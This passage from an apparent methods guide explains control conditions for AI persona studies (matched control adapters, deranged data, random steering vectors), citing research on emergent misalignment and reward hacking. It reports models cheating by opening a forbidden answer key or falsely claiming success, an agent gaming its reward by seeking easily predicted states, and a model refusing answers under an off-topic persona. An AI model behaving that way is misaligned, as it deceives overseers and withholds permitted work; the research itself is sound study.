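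*Principled Personas* tested whether expert personas lower accuracy. Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy rose or showed no significant change on 78% to 100% of the 27 tasks. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B with a moderately specialised expert for each question, which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27B with very specialised experts got significantly worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also compared experts in the right subject with experts in related and unrelated subjects. Closer expertise sometimes helped, but on many tasks the effect was inconsistent or negligible.

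In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 25 trials per question. On 198 graduate-level science questions, they compared expert personas from the question's own field, an adjacent field and an unrelated field (for example, physics, mathematics and economics for a physics question). None of these personas improved significantly on the baseline, although the baseline prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The only persona with a significant gain on these questions was a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", which raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.8 points (interval 2.9 to 16.4). One such result is not surprising given the number of model and persona combinations tested.

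For five of the six models, no expert persona significantly raised accuracy on 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry. All five expert personas raised the accuracy of the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert raised it by 8.9 points (interval 3.3 to 14.8, p = 0.002). At least two of the five had no matching subject in the test, so the benefit may come from the phrase "world-class expert" or from the longer prompt rather than from expertise in a particular field. The five comparisons also share one baseline, so an unusually low baseline score would make all five experts look better. Basil and colleagues regard the result as a quirk of this model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gains.

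Gemini 2.5 Flash had a different problem, one that affects any study using an unrelated expert as a control. When given the persona of an expert in the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of expertise. If a model gets 60% of questions right when it answers but refuses 42% of the time, its score falls to about 35%. A persona from the right field that never leads to refusals would then appear to add 25 points, even if it made the model's answers no more accurate. Researchers can detect this by reporting refusals separately from wrong answers and by including a condition with no persona.

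## Training control adapters on matched data

To control for a persona trained into an adapter, researchers train a control adapter with the same recipe on data that lacks the trait. Adding text to a prompt can't control for this kind of persona. Suppose the invented file agent learns the auditor's character from 1,000 example replies instead of from a persona prompt. Researchers would train its control adapter on replies to the same 1,000 requests, with similar length, format and vocabulary but nothing to suggest that an auditor is speaking.

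### Why the frozen model is too weak a comparison

Comparing the auditor adapter with the frozen model, which has had no extra training, measures the combined effect of the character and of fine-tuning. The effect of fine-tuning can be large. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters trained on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each adapter's reactions expressed one of six beliefs about oneself: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. The researchers trained another adapter on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events. They tested the models with a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice.

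The neutral adapters made models choose the "worthy" reply more often than before training, by 24.4 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 15.6 in Gemma-4-E4B and 13.9 in Qwen3-8B. The worthy adapters exceeded the neutral ones by 5.0 to 16.7 points. Neutral training therefore accounts for at least 45% of the worthy adapters' total gain, since 13.9 / (13.9 + 16.7) = 0.45. If the worthy adapters had been compared only with the frozen models, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of the belief.

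Averaging over the six beliefs hides this problem. A model picks one reply per situation, so the six shares add up to 100% and the changes from neutral training add up to zero. Subtracting the neutral adapter therefore changes the result for each belief but not the average, which stays at 22.0, 18.9 and 19.2 points in the same three models. Both comparisons support the main finding. In each model, the belief adapter chose its own belief more often than the neutral adapter with the same random seed in all 18 combinations of belief and seed.

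When Wu and colleagues gave the models messages from users in distress, the neutral adapter also suggested seeking help less often than the untrained model did, by 33 points in Llama and 23 in Qwen. They attribute this to training a model to speak as an ordinary person. The file agent might similarly ask fewer questions if its training replies are short and chatty, no matter who is supposed to be speaking.

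### Matching the recipe

Two adapters have the same recipe if the following settings agree:

| Keep the same | What a difference could do |
|---|---|
| Base model and numerical precision | Give the adapters different starting points |
| Rank, α and target modules (the weight matrices that receive an adapter) | Let one adapter store more, or reach parts of the model that the other can't |
| Learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of updates | Move one set of weights further |
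| System prompt and user requests | Teach the two adapters different topics |
| Reply length and format | Teach one adapter to write longer replies, or to use lists |
| Which tokens count in training | Teach one adapter to imitate the user as well as the reply |

Wu and colleagues adapted four attention matrices with a rank of 16 and an α of 32, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of eight. Each adapter had about 343 examples, including those set aside for validation. GPT-4o wrote all seven replies to a given situation in a single call, which is a good way to keep their style and level of detail similar.

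The number of updates and the number of trained tokens can both match only if the replies are equally long. With 1,000 examples, batches of eight and three passes through the data, each of the file agent's adapters receives 375 updates. If the auditor's replies average 60 tokens and the control replies average 40, one adapter trains on 180,000 reply tokens and the other on 120,000. Training the control for longer would make up the difference, but would take about 563 updates. It is better to match the lengths of the replies while writing them.

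Early stopping can also give adapters different amounts of training. Wu and colleagues stopped each run when the loss on held-out situations no longer improved, and kept the best checkpoint. The rule is the same for every adapter, but one may stop after three passes through the data and another after seven. Training every adapter for the same number of updates avoids this, but risks overtraining on the easier dataset.

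A control adapter can have almost no effect even when its training recipe matches the persona adapter's. A chat model already writes plain, helpful replies, so training on more of them may barely change its weights. The control is then close to the frozen model and controls for little. Researchers can detect this by comparing the size of the weight change sBA in the two adapters. If the control's change is much smaller, they can add a second control trained on a character that, like the persona, is new to the model but has nothing to do with files, such as a retired gardener.

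The opposite problem is a control that has a relevant character of its own. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) fine-tuned models on replies that another model had revised to fit a constitution, a list of principles for how an AI should behave. One constitution described a virtuous agent, one a subordinate agent and one a generic agent. All three conditions involved fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone can't explain a difference between them. But the generic constitution describes a helpful and harmless agent, which makes it a reasonable baseline for measuring what virtue adds to ordinary safety training but a poor one for measuring the effect of safety training itself.

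Both adapters also need several seeds. The seed determines the starting values of the matrix A and the order of the training examples, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce agents that behave differently. Here are invented confirmation rates for the file agent:

| Seed | Auditor adapter | Control adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 26% | 7 |
| 2 | 39% | 31% | 8 |
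| 3 | 36% | 27% | 9 |
| Mean | 36% | 28% | 8 |

The frozen model asks for confirmation in 20% of episodes, so half of the 16-point total comes from fine-tuning and half from the character. With one run per condition and unmatched seeds, the researchers could have found a difference of 2 points (33 − 31) or 13 (39 − 26). Pairing adapters by seed helps here because seed 2 raises both rates. It may not always help, since the same seed can affect training on two datasets differently.

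### Matching the words in the replies

Vocabulary matching works for training replies much as it does for prompts. Suppose a user asks the file agent what is in an old folder. A pair of matched training replies might look like this:

| Dataset | Reply |
|---|---|
| Auditor | I'm an auditor, and I have handled old records with care for twenty years. This folder holds 40 files, of which 12 are duplicates. |
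| Control | This folder holds 40 files, of which 12 are duplicates. The rest are old records that an auditor handled with care over twenty years. |

Both replies have 24 words and give the same facts about the 40 files and 12 duplicates. They share 13 content words, and the control has one more, "rest", so the Jaccard similarity is 13/14, or 0.93.

The control reply still has the weakness of a third-person description, because it places an auditor near the files. Researchers can avoid this more easily in a training set than in a single prompt, because the word counts only need to match across all 1,000 replies, not within each pair. "Auditor" can appear in a reply about a magazine subscription, and "records" in one about a sports club. The similarity score is then based on each word's count in the whole dataset.

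A simpler option is to remove the telltale words from both datasets. Wu and colleagues rejected any reply that contained a belief label. Words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies for any belief, and in none of the training prompts. This works when a reply can express the trait without naming it, such as when "I'll only mess it up again" expresses incompetence.

Researchers should also match how often the training replies contain the outcome being measured. If 30% of the auditor's training replies ask the user to confirm something, 30% of the control replies should too. Otherwise the auditor adapter may ask more often simply because its training data contained more such requests.

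Wu and colleagues compared adapters trained on the same sentences expressing the belief, presented in four ways: as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of somebody called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record, and as examples on a therapy worksheet. Llama-3.1-8B then chose the trained belief more often at questionnaire levels that training hadn't covered, by 22.0, 16.5, 13.8 and 11.2 points respectively. The sentences therefore had about half as much effect as worksheet examples as they did as the model's own replies. The other half of the effect seems to depend on the model producing the sentences as its own replies, although the four versions also differed in format. The worksheet adapter is closer to a vocabulary-matched prompt than to a trait-free control, because its sentences still express the belief.

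### Testing whether the adapter only repeats phrases

An adapter can pass a test by reproducing its training replies. To check for this, a researcher can search the training data for every five-word sequence in the test replies. In the first-person study, none of the 576 questionnaire replies appeared word for word in the training data, and 1.7% (about ten) shared a five-word sequence with it.

This search misses paraphrases, so Wu and colleagues also measured similarity in meaning. They split the test items into thirds by how much more closely the reply for the trained belief resembled the training data than the other five replies did. The shift towards the trained belief was 39 points in the top third and 15 in the bottom third. Removing the most similar situations and replies from the test changed the estimates by at most 2.2 points, so the effect doesn't depend on this resemblance.

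A stronger check is to measure a behaviour that the training replies hardly contain. Wu and colleagues gave models factual questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the belief that they are incapable gave this option 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as models trained on the opposite belief. The phrase's frequency in the training replies doesn't explain the result, because it occurred in 4 of the 343 replies for being incapable and 5 of the replies for being worthless, yet the belief of being worthless had a smaller effect on this task in every set of adapters. Because the comparison is between opposite beliefs, it doesn't show whether one adapter made the model more hesitant or the other made it less hesitant, but comparing each with the neutral adapter could.

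The file agent writes its own text, so researchers would search its confirmation requests for five-word sequences from the training replies. They should run the same search on requests from the control adapter and the frozen model, because stock phrases such as "would you like me to" will turn up anyway. If 40% of the auditor adapter's requests overlap with its training replies and 38% of the frozen model's do, the overlap is mostly ordinary English. If only 5% of the frozen model's requests overlap, the adapter is probably reusing phrases. The researchers could then remove every training reply that contains a request, train both adapters again and see whether the difference remains.

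### Matched pairs in research on emergent misalignment

The largest set of matched control adapters comes from research on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, as in the insecure-code experiments mentioned earlier. This research overlaps with persona research because some researchers explain emergent misalignment as the model taking on a malicious character.

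Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets that induce this effect, which gave 104 adapters. They also trained 104 control adapters with the same settings (rank 32, α of 64, a learning rate of 0.00001 and one pass through the data). For 12 of the datasets, the control data has the same prompts but good replies, such as sound medical advice instead of harmful advice.

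They scored eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. If r is the share of a model's replies that show the behaviour, the shift is

Δ = (r after training − r before training) / (1 − r before training)

A rise from 20% to 40%, for example, gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A value of 1 means every reply shows the behaviour, and a negative value means training made it rarer. They dropped test prompts from the same subject area as the training data to avoid scoring repetition of the training task. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice is not scored on medical prompts.

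The table has five of the eight behaviours, averaged over models and datasets:

| Behaviour | Inducing adapters | Control adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Average shift, all eight behaviours | 0.233 | −0.023 |

Training on the same prompts with good replies produced almost no misalignment, so the bad replies are responsible for the shift. This also rules out the test prompts provoking bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model. Loss of ability is an unlikely explanation because the inducing adapters lost only 1.36 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, while the controls gained 0.14.

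The figures for deception are harder to interpret because the control adapters, trained on good replies, made models less deceptive than before training. The inducing adapters, trained on bad replies, raised deception by 0.429 from its level before training, but the gap between the two kinds of adapter is 0.543. About a fifth of that gap comes from training on the good replies. A study that reports only the gap would overstate the effect of the bad replies, so both shifts belong in the results.

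An average near zero might also mean that the controls learned little, since good replies are close to what these models already write. The fall in deception is evidence against this for at least some of the controls, but the sizes of the weight changes would be better evidence.

The insecure-code dataset has a poorly matched control, which contains secure code but shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure version. In Ministral-3-14B, training on this control produced a shift of 0.275, larger than the average shift from data meant to cause misalignment. No other control produced a shift above 0.090. Domingues and colleagues conclude that training on code in general may explain part of this model's shift after training on insecure code.

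The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the same secure-code data had little effect on the other seven models. Ministral also changed more than any other model under the inducing datasets, with an average shift of 0.565, and lost an average of 6.67 points of ability, so it may be easily changed by training. The result could also come from an unlucky run, since the study used a single seed for each adapter. (The main text says each pair shares a seed, but the appendix lists the seed among the differences.) Writing secure solutions to the insecure-code prompts and training with three seeds would separate these explanations.

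Qwen3.8-27B's average shift was 0.001 even after training on the bad data, so there was no meaningful effect to compare with the controls. The adapters modified the attention matrices in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, and the researchers suggest that they had little influence because of this unusual architecture. Using the same target modules keeps a comparison fair within a model, but it doesn't ensure that the adapters modify a similar share of different models.

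### When the benign comparison misbehaves too

Researchers can also keep the replies and change the prompts. In the original insecure-code experiments, requesting the code for a security course largely removed the broad misalignment, which suggested that the apparent intent mattered more than the code.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions of the data and got a different result. Each trained model gave 400 answers to eight questions unrelated to code, and another language model judged the answers.

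| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | 0% |
| Insecure code | 1.8% to 5.2% |
| The same code for an educational purpose | 4.5% to 8.0% |

The ranges cover several training runs. The educational code caused at least as much misalignment as the insecure code, so suggested bad intent can't explain the effect in this model. Comparing the insecure code only with the frozen model would make intent seem to be the cause. The actual cause could be something the two datasets share, such as the vulnerabilities or the large amount of code, or it could be fine-tuning itself. Training on secure code with matched prompts would help narrow this down.

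The judged rates are rough because they come from one model and eight questions, and the judge tended to use only about ten different scores. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a finer measure, the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned answers to the same prompts. By this measure, the first training update on insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the first update on educational code did. This was true in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% as large as the push the two datasets had in common.

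Most of that push was apparently unrelated to insecure code. Nadaf also measured the cosine between each update and the direction that favours misaligned answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat, higher still for a scrambled version of the insecure-code data, and almost zero for a random direction. Training on nearly any real text moved this measure the same way, so a comparison with the frozen model would show an apparent effect for nearly any dataset.

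An educational purpose therefore controls for apparent intent, but researchers shouldn't assume that it leaves behaviour unchanged. The same is true of the file agent's control replies. Suppose they come from a polite office assistant. If politeness makes an agent ask before acting, the control adapter will also raise the confirmation rate, and the auditor's character will seem to add little. Researchers can detect this by comparing both adapters with the frozen model.

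### How much a calm tone adds

When an adapter is trained on data with an emotional tone, any improvement may have a cause other than that tone. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) includes an adapter that tests whether the tone is responsible. The paper uses "functional welfare" to mean behaviour that resembles good or bad moods and varies with how well a model represents itself as doing, whether or not the model feels anything.

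Gemma 3 27B received up to seven rejections in a row and then had a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. The model misbehaved in 64.7% of cases after seven rejections and in 49.2% after seven neutral replies.

They then trained three kinds of adapter on 6,000 of the model's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems. For the first kind, the model narrated its solutions in a calm tone, and the data also contained 1,500 review episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error. The second kind used the same review episodes but a neutral tone. The third used the calm tone without review episodes. They trained each kind with three seeds, using rank 32 and 375 updates.

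In the main test, the frozen model produced the conversations and every adapter continued the same ones, so no adapter could behave better merely because its own earlier replies had been calmer. The table gives the change in misbehaviour relative to the frozen model, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the paper's reported differences between the two kinds of history.

| Adapter | After seven rejections | After seven neutral replies |
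|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with review | −18.5 | −14.7 |
| Neutral narration with review | −16.3 | −18.3 |
| Calm narration without review | −11.7 | −14.3 |

The neutral narration adapter cut misbehaviour by 16.3 points (interval 12.5 to 20.4), and the calm adapter cut it by 18.5. The calm tone therefore added 2.2 points, about an eighth of the calm adapter's total, which is small next to the uncertainty in the neutral figure. The review episodes added more, 18.5 − 11.7 = 6.8 points. Without the neutral adapter, readers might have credited all 18.5 points to the calm tone.

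The neutral replies provide another test of the emotional explanation. If calm training worked by making rejection less frustrating, it should mainly reduce the 15.5 points of extra misbehaviour that rejection causes. The calm adapter with review reduced it by 3.8 points and the neutral one increased it by 2.0, but neither change was clearly different from zero. Most of the improvement also appeared without rejection, so it probably comes from something the adapters share, such as training on correct solutions, narrating the work, or fine-tuning of any sort.

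The design can't show which of these matters because it lacks both an adapter trained on the same solutions without narration and one trained with neutral narration and no review. If the effects of tone and review simply add together, the latter would have cut misbehaviour by about 11.7 − 2.2 = 9.5 points.

On the same rejection histories, a judge rated the frozen model's frustration at 4.63 out of 10. The calm adapter with review lowered this rating by 1.47 points and the neutral one by 0.68, but the calm adapter misbehaved almost as often as the neutral one.

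Emotional content may matter more in two other interventions from the same study. Jhaveri and colleagues trained one adapter towards a joyful character and another on documents that present failure as a normal part of long efforts. These cut misbehaviour after rejection by 29.2 and 39.1 points respectively, and cut the extra misbehaviour due to rejection by 12.5 and 18.7 points. But each was a single run, and the test had no neutral counterpart for either. Both adapters also made the model worse at correcting errors, so they may have changed it in ways unrelated to mood. The neutral narration adapter can't serve as their control, because it was trained on mathematics solutions, and the joyful character's adapter had rank 128 instead of 32. To attribute the joyful adapter's effect to joy, researchers would have to train an adapter for an even-tempered character with the same pipeline and compare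 the two on the same histories.

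## Controls that scramble the training content or randomise the direction

A neutral control adapter is trained on sensible replies that lack the trait. Researchers can also keep the amount and form of an intervention while destroying its meaning. If the scrambled version works as well as the original, the meaning probably didn't produce the effect.

| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys |
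|---|---|---|
| Deranged training data | Every prompt and every reply | The match between prompts and replies |
| Random words in the same format | Length, fields and number of examples | Vocabulary and meaning |
| Extra updates | The amount of computation | All the added text |
| Random vector | The size of a change to the model's internal state | Its direction |
| Label-shuffled vector | The size, and the replies used to compute the vector | The split between replies with and without the trait |

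A derangement is a reordering that leaves no item in its original place. Deranging the replies in a training set removes only the information in how they are paired with requests, so a persona can survive it. Suppose researchers derange the 1,000 training replies of the invented records auditor. A request to list a folder might now get the reply "I'm an auditor, and I have moved the invoices with care." The reply no longer fits the request, but it still sounds like an auditor. An adapter trained on these replies could easily learn the character, so it can't serve as a control without the trait. It tests whether the auditor's manner is enough without sensible answers.

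Replacing the training text with random words removes the persona, but an agent that trains only on random words may start to produce them. It would then ask for confirmation less often because it can't do the task. This control works best when the scrambled text fills a separate field and the agent also has ordinary training on its task.

### Scrambled predictions in a household simulator

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a separate paper from the one on redefined words, used most of these controls in a study of agent training. It did not test personas. The study trained Qwen3-4B to do household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, with at most 50 steps per chore. It used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward, and rewarded the agent only for finishing the chore.

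Some agents also had an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that trained them to predict correctly what they would observe next. At each step, the agent filled in a short form with its predictions, such as its next location and whether any objects would be visible. This training might help an agent learn how its environment works, and the scrambled versions test whether it does.

The table gives success rates. The first three columns come from checks late in training, each an average over 192 games. The last column comes from a separate test of the finished agent on 140 games. A dash means there was only one run.

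| Added training | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 | Final test, seed 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 39.1% | 51.6% | 42.9% |
| Extra updates on the same data | 48.9% | – | – | 48.6% |
| Random words without the form | 61.5% | – | – | 67.9% |
| Correct forms | 69.3% | 63.5% | 50.0% | 68.6% |
| Random words in the form | 73.4% | 77.6% | 60.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct forms at the wrong steps | 76.0% | 60.4% | 48.9% | 81.4% |

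With seed 0, correct forms raised success by almost 20 points, but forms from the wrong steps and forms full of random words raised it at least as much. Without these scrambled versions, the gain from correct forms would look like good evidence that predicting the environment helps an agent act in it. Wang registered how to interpret the random-word run before it finished. A similar gain would suggest that the update and its format explained the improvement from correct forms, while a result near the baseline would suggest that information about the environment did.

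As a compute-matched control, the extra updates doubled the number of passes over the agent's own experience without adding text, and success barely changed. Wang also replaced the auxiliary update with random positive and negative noise of matched size, and success was 43.2%. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come from extra computation or random changes to the weights. Learning to write new text does seem to matter, even when the text is useless.

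The prompt is another possible explanation for the 20-point gain, because agents with the auxiliary loss also had to write the forms. In a separate pair of runs, an agent that wrote forms and earned a reward for accurate ones succeeded in 51.6% of games, compared with 52.6% for an agent that did not write forms. The prompt is therefore unlikely to account for the gain. However, this pair used a different variant of the learning algorithm, and a benefit from the prompt could have offset some harm from the reward.

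### How far to trust the order of results

Correct forms did not consistently do worse than forms from the wrong steps. With seed 0, both kinds of scrambled form beat the correct ones, but correct forms beat those from the wrong steps by 3.1 points with seed 42 and by 1.1 points with seed 96. Over the three seeds, correct forms averaged 60.9% and forms from the wrong steps averaged 61.8%.

Forms containing random words beat correct forms with all three seeds, by 4.1, 14.1 and 10.9 points. This result is more consistent, but it still comes from only three runs of each condition. Wang warns against ranking conditions that are close together and treats a gap as categorical only if it is at least 25 points and the intervals don't overlap.

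The ranking of the conditions can also depend on the test. With seed 42, correct forms scored 3.1 points higher than misplaced ones late in training, but 10 points lower in the final test (57.9% against 67.9%). With seed 0, random words without a form scored 7.8 points lower than correct forms during training, but less than a point lower in the final test.

These results show that the agent could get most or all of the gain without correct content, but showing that correct content adds nothing would take an equivalence test. For seeds 0, 42 and 96, the late-training differences between correct and misplaced forms are −6.7, 3.1 and 1.1 points. The 95% interval from these three values runs from about −14 to 12 points, so correct content could still increase or reduce the gain by a meaningful amount.

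The content may also matter in other models. When Wang repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, two of the three agents trained on correct forms fell to 0% success and stayed there, while the third reached 72.4%. The single agent trained on misplaced forms reached 78.6%. Correct forms may be riskier at this size, but one run on misplaced forms can't establish that, because it would avoid collapse a third of the time even if two-thirds of all runs collapsed regardless of what the forms contained.

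A scrambled control is useful only if there is an effect to explain. In an online shopping simulator, one run with correct forms gave 71.4% and misplaced forms gave 70.3%, against a baseline of 60.4%. But a second run with correct forms gave only 50.5%, so it isn't clear that the forms helped in this task at all.

### Error reports attached to the wrong programs

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), a preregistered study of code repair, tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct could learn from descriptions of errors in failed programs. One adapter trained on 1,964 examples, each with a programming task, a failed program and the error it caused. A placebo adapter trained on the same error descriptions, reassigned so that each accompanied the wrong task. Both adapters had rank 16 and an α of 32, and trained for 491 updates.

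The test used 40 tasks that were hard for the model. Each version of the model had four attempts per task, the first two without feedback and the last two with its own failed program and the actual error. Even the model without an adapter therefore received some error information, so the comparison measures what training on errors added to that.

| Version | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 8 |
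| Adapter with correct error descriptions | 8 |
| Adapter with deranged error descriptions | 10 |

İşcan had required the content adapter to solve at least four more tasks than each of the other two adapters, and it missed that margin against both. The study therefore found no evidence that the content of the errors helped.

This comparison is weak evidence that the content doesn't help. The two adapters had different results on only four tasks, and the content adapter solved one of these while the placebo solved three. Even if the content adapter had solved all four, the one-sided p-value would have been (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A task also counted as solved if the program passed just the public tests. İşcan planned to run a hidden set of tests only if the first result was positive, and it wasn't, so those tests never ran.

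This outcome is not visible in the training loss, which fell from 0.54 to 0.0018 for the content adapter and from 0.49 to 0.0014 for the placebo. The model fitted the placebo's wrong pairings as closely as the correct ones, so a low loss is not evidence that an adapter has learned how errors relate to programs.

The same study tested error information in prompts. A pilot showed that one control, meant to remove only the error facts, had also replaced the programming task with a generic one, so almost any prompt would have beaten it. İşcan restored the task before the main run. The corrected control then led to 12 solved tasks, compared with 10 for the prompt with real error information and 8 for a prompt with errors from another task. The two controls differed by four tasks even though neither contained relevant error information, perhaps because wrong facts mislead a model in a way that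 blank ones don't.

### Checking that the adapter is loaded

We would expect a result of 8 against 8 if the software had never loaded the content adapter. For each task, İşcan also recorded the largest share of public tests that any of the four attempts passed. The average was 0.40329 both with the content adapter and without one, which looks even more suspicious.

Each version solved four tasks that the other did not. This difference is not conclusive, because the versions used different random seeds, and even two copies of the same model would solve different tasks with different seeds.

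İşcan describes three checks meant to rule out a loading failure:

1. With the same seed, the model had to give different output with and without the content adapter. Switching the adapter off then had to restore the original output byte for byte.
2. İşcan rebuilt 12 of the prompts from the later attempts and compared their hashes (short codes computed from the text) with the stored ones. All 12 matched.
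3. The numbers of blind and error-informed attempts had to match the plan. They did, with 280 and 200.

Only the first check tests whether the adapter loaded. The second confirms which prompts the model received, and the third confirms that the experiment ran the planned number of attempts. Both would pass with no adapter loaded, but they are worth running because a wrong prompt or a missing batch can also produce a false null result.

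The first check should cover every adapter, including the placebo. If a placebo fails to load, researchers are actually comparing against the untreated model, and the results may still look normal. For the file agent, researchers could run ten fixed requests with each adapter on and off, using the same seed or always choosing the most probable token. They should repeat this inside the program that runs the episodes, since an adapter can load correctly in a test script but be missing from the server that the agent uses.

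Different output shows only that the adapter does something. Whether it has given the agent the intended character needs a separate manipulation check.

### Random directions in activation steering

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal state while it generates text. At a given layer, this state is a long list of numbers for each token, and adding a vector of the same length shifts it in some direction. Steering adds no text to the prompt and changes no weights, so filler text and control adapters have no direct equivalent. The usual substitute is a random vector of equal magnitude.

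Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, steered OLMo-3-7B towards four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. To find the direction for a trait, they had the model write replies that showed it and replies that showed its opposite. They averaged the internal state over each set and subtracted:

v = mean state with the trait − mean state with the opposite

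They then added this vector to the state h at one layer:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction. μ is the average length of the internal state at that layer, so c sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of that average. If μ is 50 and c is 0.1, the added vector has length 5, whatever the original length of v.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used random and shuffled vectors as controls to validate the steering effect. They measured the effect as the change in a trait score that another model gave to the replies. Vectors from a checkpoint 0.22% of the way through pretraining already raised these scores, and early vectors also worked on the finished chat model.

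Adding a random vector of the same length as the trait vector tests whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the two vectors are nearly orthogonal. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude.

A label-shuffled vector is a closer match than a random vector, which may point in a direction the model hardly uses. The researcher pools the two sets of replies, splits them at random and subtracts the averages as before. The result reflects how the model's replies ordinarily vary, such as in topic and length.

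Shuffling can leave some of the trait behind by accident. Suppose there are 100 replies of each kind, and a random split puts 54 evil replies in one group and 46 in the other. The difference between the averages then contains 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 of the original trait vector. That sounds negligible, but the rest of the shuffled vector is also small, because most of the variation averages out. If the rest has 0.28 of the trait vector's length, the cosine with the trait is

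0.08 / √(0.08² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.27

When scaled up to full size, the shuffled vector pushes the model towards evil about a quarter as much as the real vector does. If the first group had 46 evil replies, the shuffled vector would push the model equally far away from evil.

A quarter may be enough to matter, because the earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract still steered the model, even though their cosine with the final ones was only about 0.3. The remedy is to put exactly 50 replies of each kind in each group and to use several different splits.

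Control vectors can also lower a trait score without containing any of the trait. In an invented example, the unsteered model scores 30 for sycophancy, a random vector gives 24 and the sycophancy vector gives 42. The random vector may have made replies vaguer, and a judge is unlikely to score a vague reply as flattery. The sycophancy vector then adds 12 points relative to the unsteered model but 18 relative to the random vector. As with the control adapters that made models less deceptive, the control's own effect accounts for part of the larger difference, in this case 6 of the 18 points.

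### Why equal size can mean unequal disruption

Two vectors of the same length can change a model's output by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and weakly to others. For a small added vector δ, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jδ, where the matrix J gives how sensitive each output score is to each component of the internal state. If the outputs move by 8 for each unit in one direction and by 0.5 in another, equal-length vectors in those directions differ sixteenfold in effect.

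A random vector may have no effect because the model is insensitive to its direction. Any effect from the real vector would then be enough to pass the comparison. A random vector can also have too strong an effect, because researchers usually choose the size of the push to suit the real vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose the size, c, to keep the steered text coherent, but a value that suits a trait vector may be too large for another direction.

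Besides the auxiliary loss, Wang tried training the agent with a reward based on changes in its prediction accuracy. With seed 0, this reduced success from 49.5% to 1.0%, whereas a random reward with the same variance at each step reduced it only to 23.4%. The agent could influence only the accuracy-based reward, which it did by settling into situations that were easy to predict.

One solution is to match the disruption directly. The researcher runs the model on neutral prompts and measures how far steering changes its probabilities for the next token. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

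D = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

where p and q are the probabilities of token x without and with steering. The researcher then adjusts the size of each random vector until its average D equals that of the trait vector. This can require a much longer random vector, so results at equal length belong in the report as well. Using 20 or more random vectors also helps, because a single one may happen to be unusually harmless or harmful.

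### Checking fluency and general ability

Scrambled data and random vectors can damage a model, and the damage alone may make an agent look cautious or agreeable. Every condition therefore needs checks of fluency and ability on tasks unrelated to the trait.

To check fluency, a person or another model can rate how coherent the replies are without knowing which condition produced them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a judge model score coherence separately from the trait. Researchers who drop incoherent replies from the results should report how many there were. If a random vector makes 40% of replies incoherent and the trait vector 5%, the remaining replies are no longer comparable.

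To check for a loss of ability, İşcan set aside 12 control tasks and allowed the content adapter to fall at most two tasks short of the original model in blind attempts. The adapter solved four and the original model solved three. This check would catch a severe loss, but 12 tasks are too few to detect a moderate one, and the rule did not cover the placebo adapter.

A check of ability has to measure whether the agent finishes tasks, because an agent that no longer works can still issue valid commands. Wang examined an agent, built on a smaller model, that had collapsed under the prediction reward. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, against 17.3% for a healthy agent, and every prediction it wrote followed the required format. But it repeated its previous action 93% of the time and completed no chores.

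The last example uses invented results for the file agent, steered with an auditor vector or one of two random vectors of the same length. The simple tasks involve only listing and reading files.

| Condition | Asks for confirmation | Valid commands | Simple tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20% | 98% | 90% |
| Auditor vector | 34% | 97% | 88% |
| Random vector A | 21% | 97% | 89% |
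| Random vector B | 9% | 95% | 35% |

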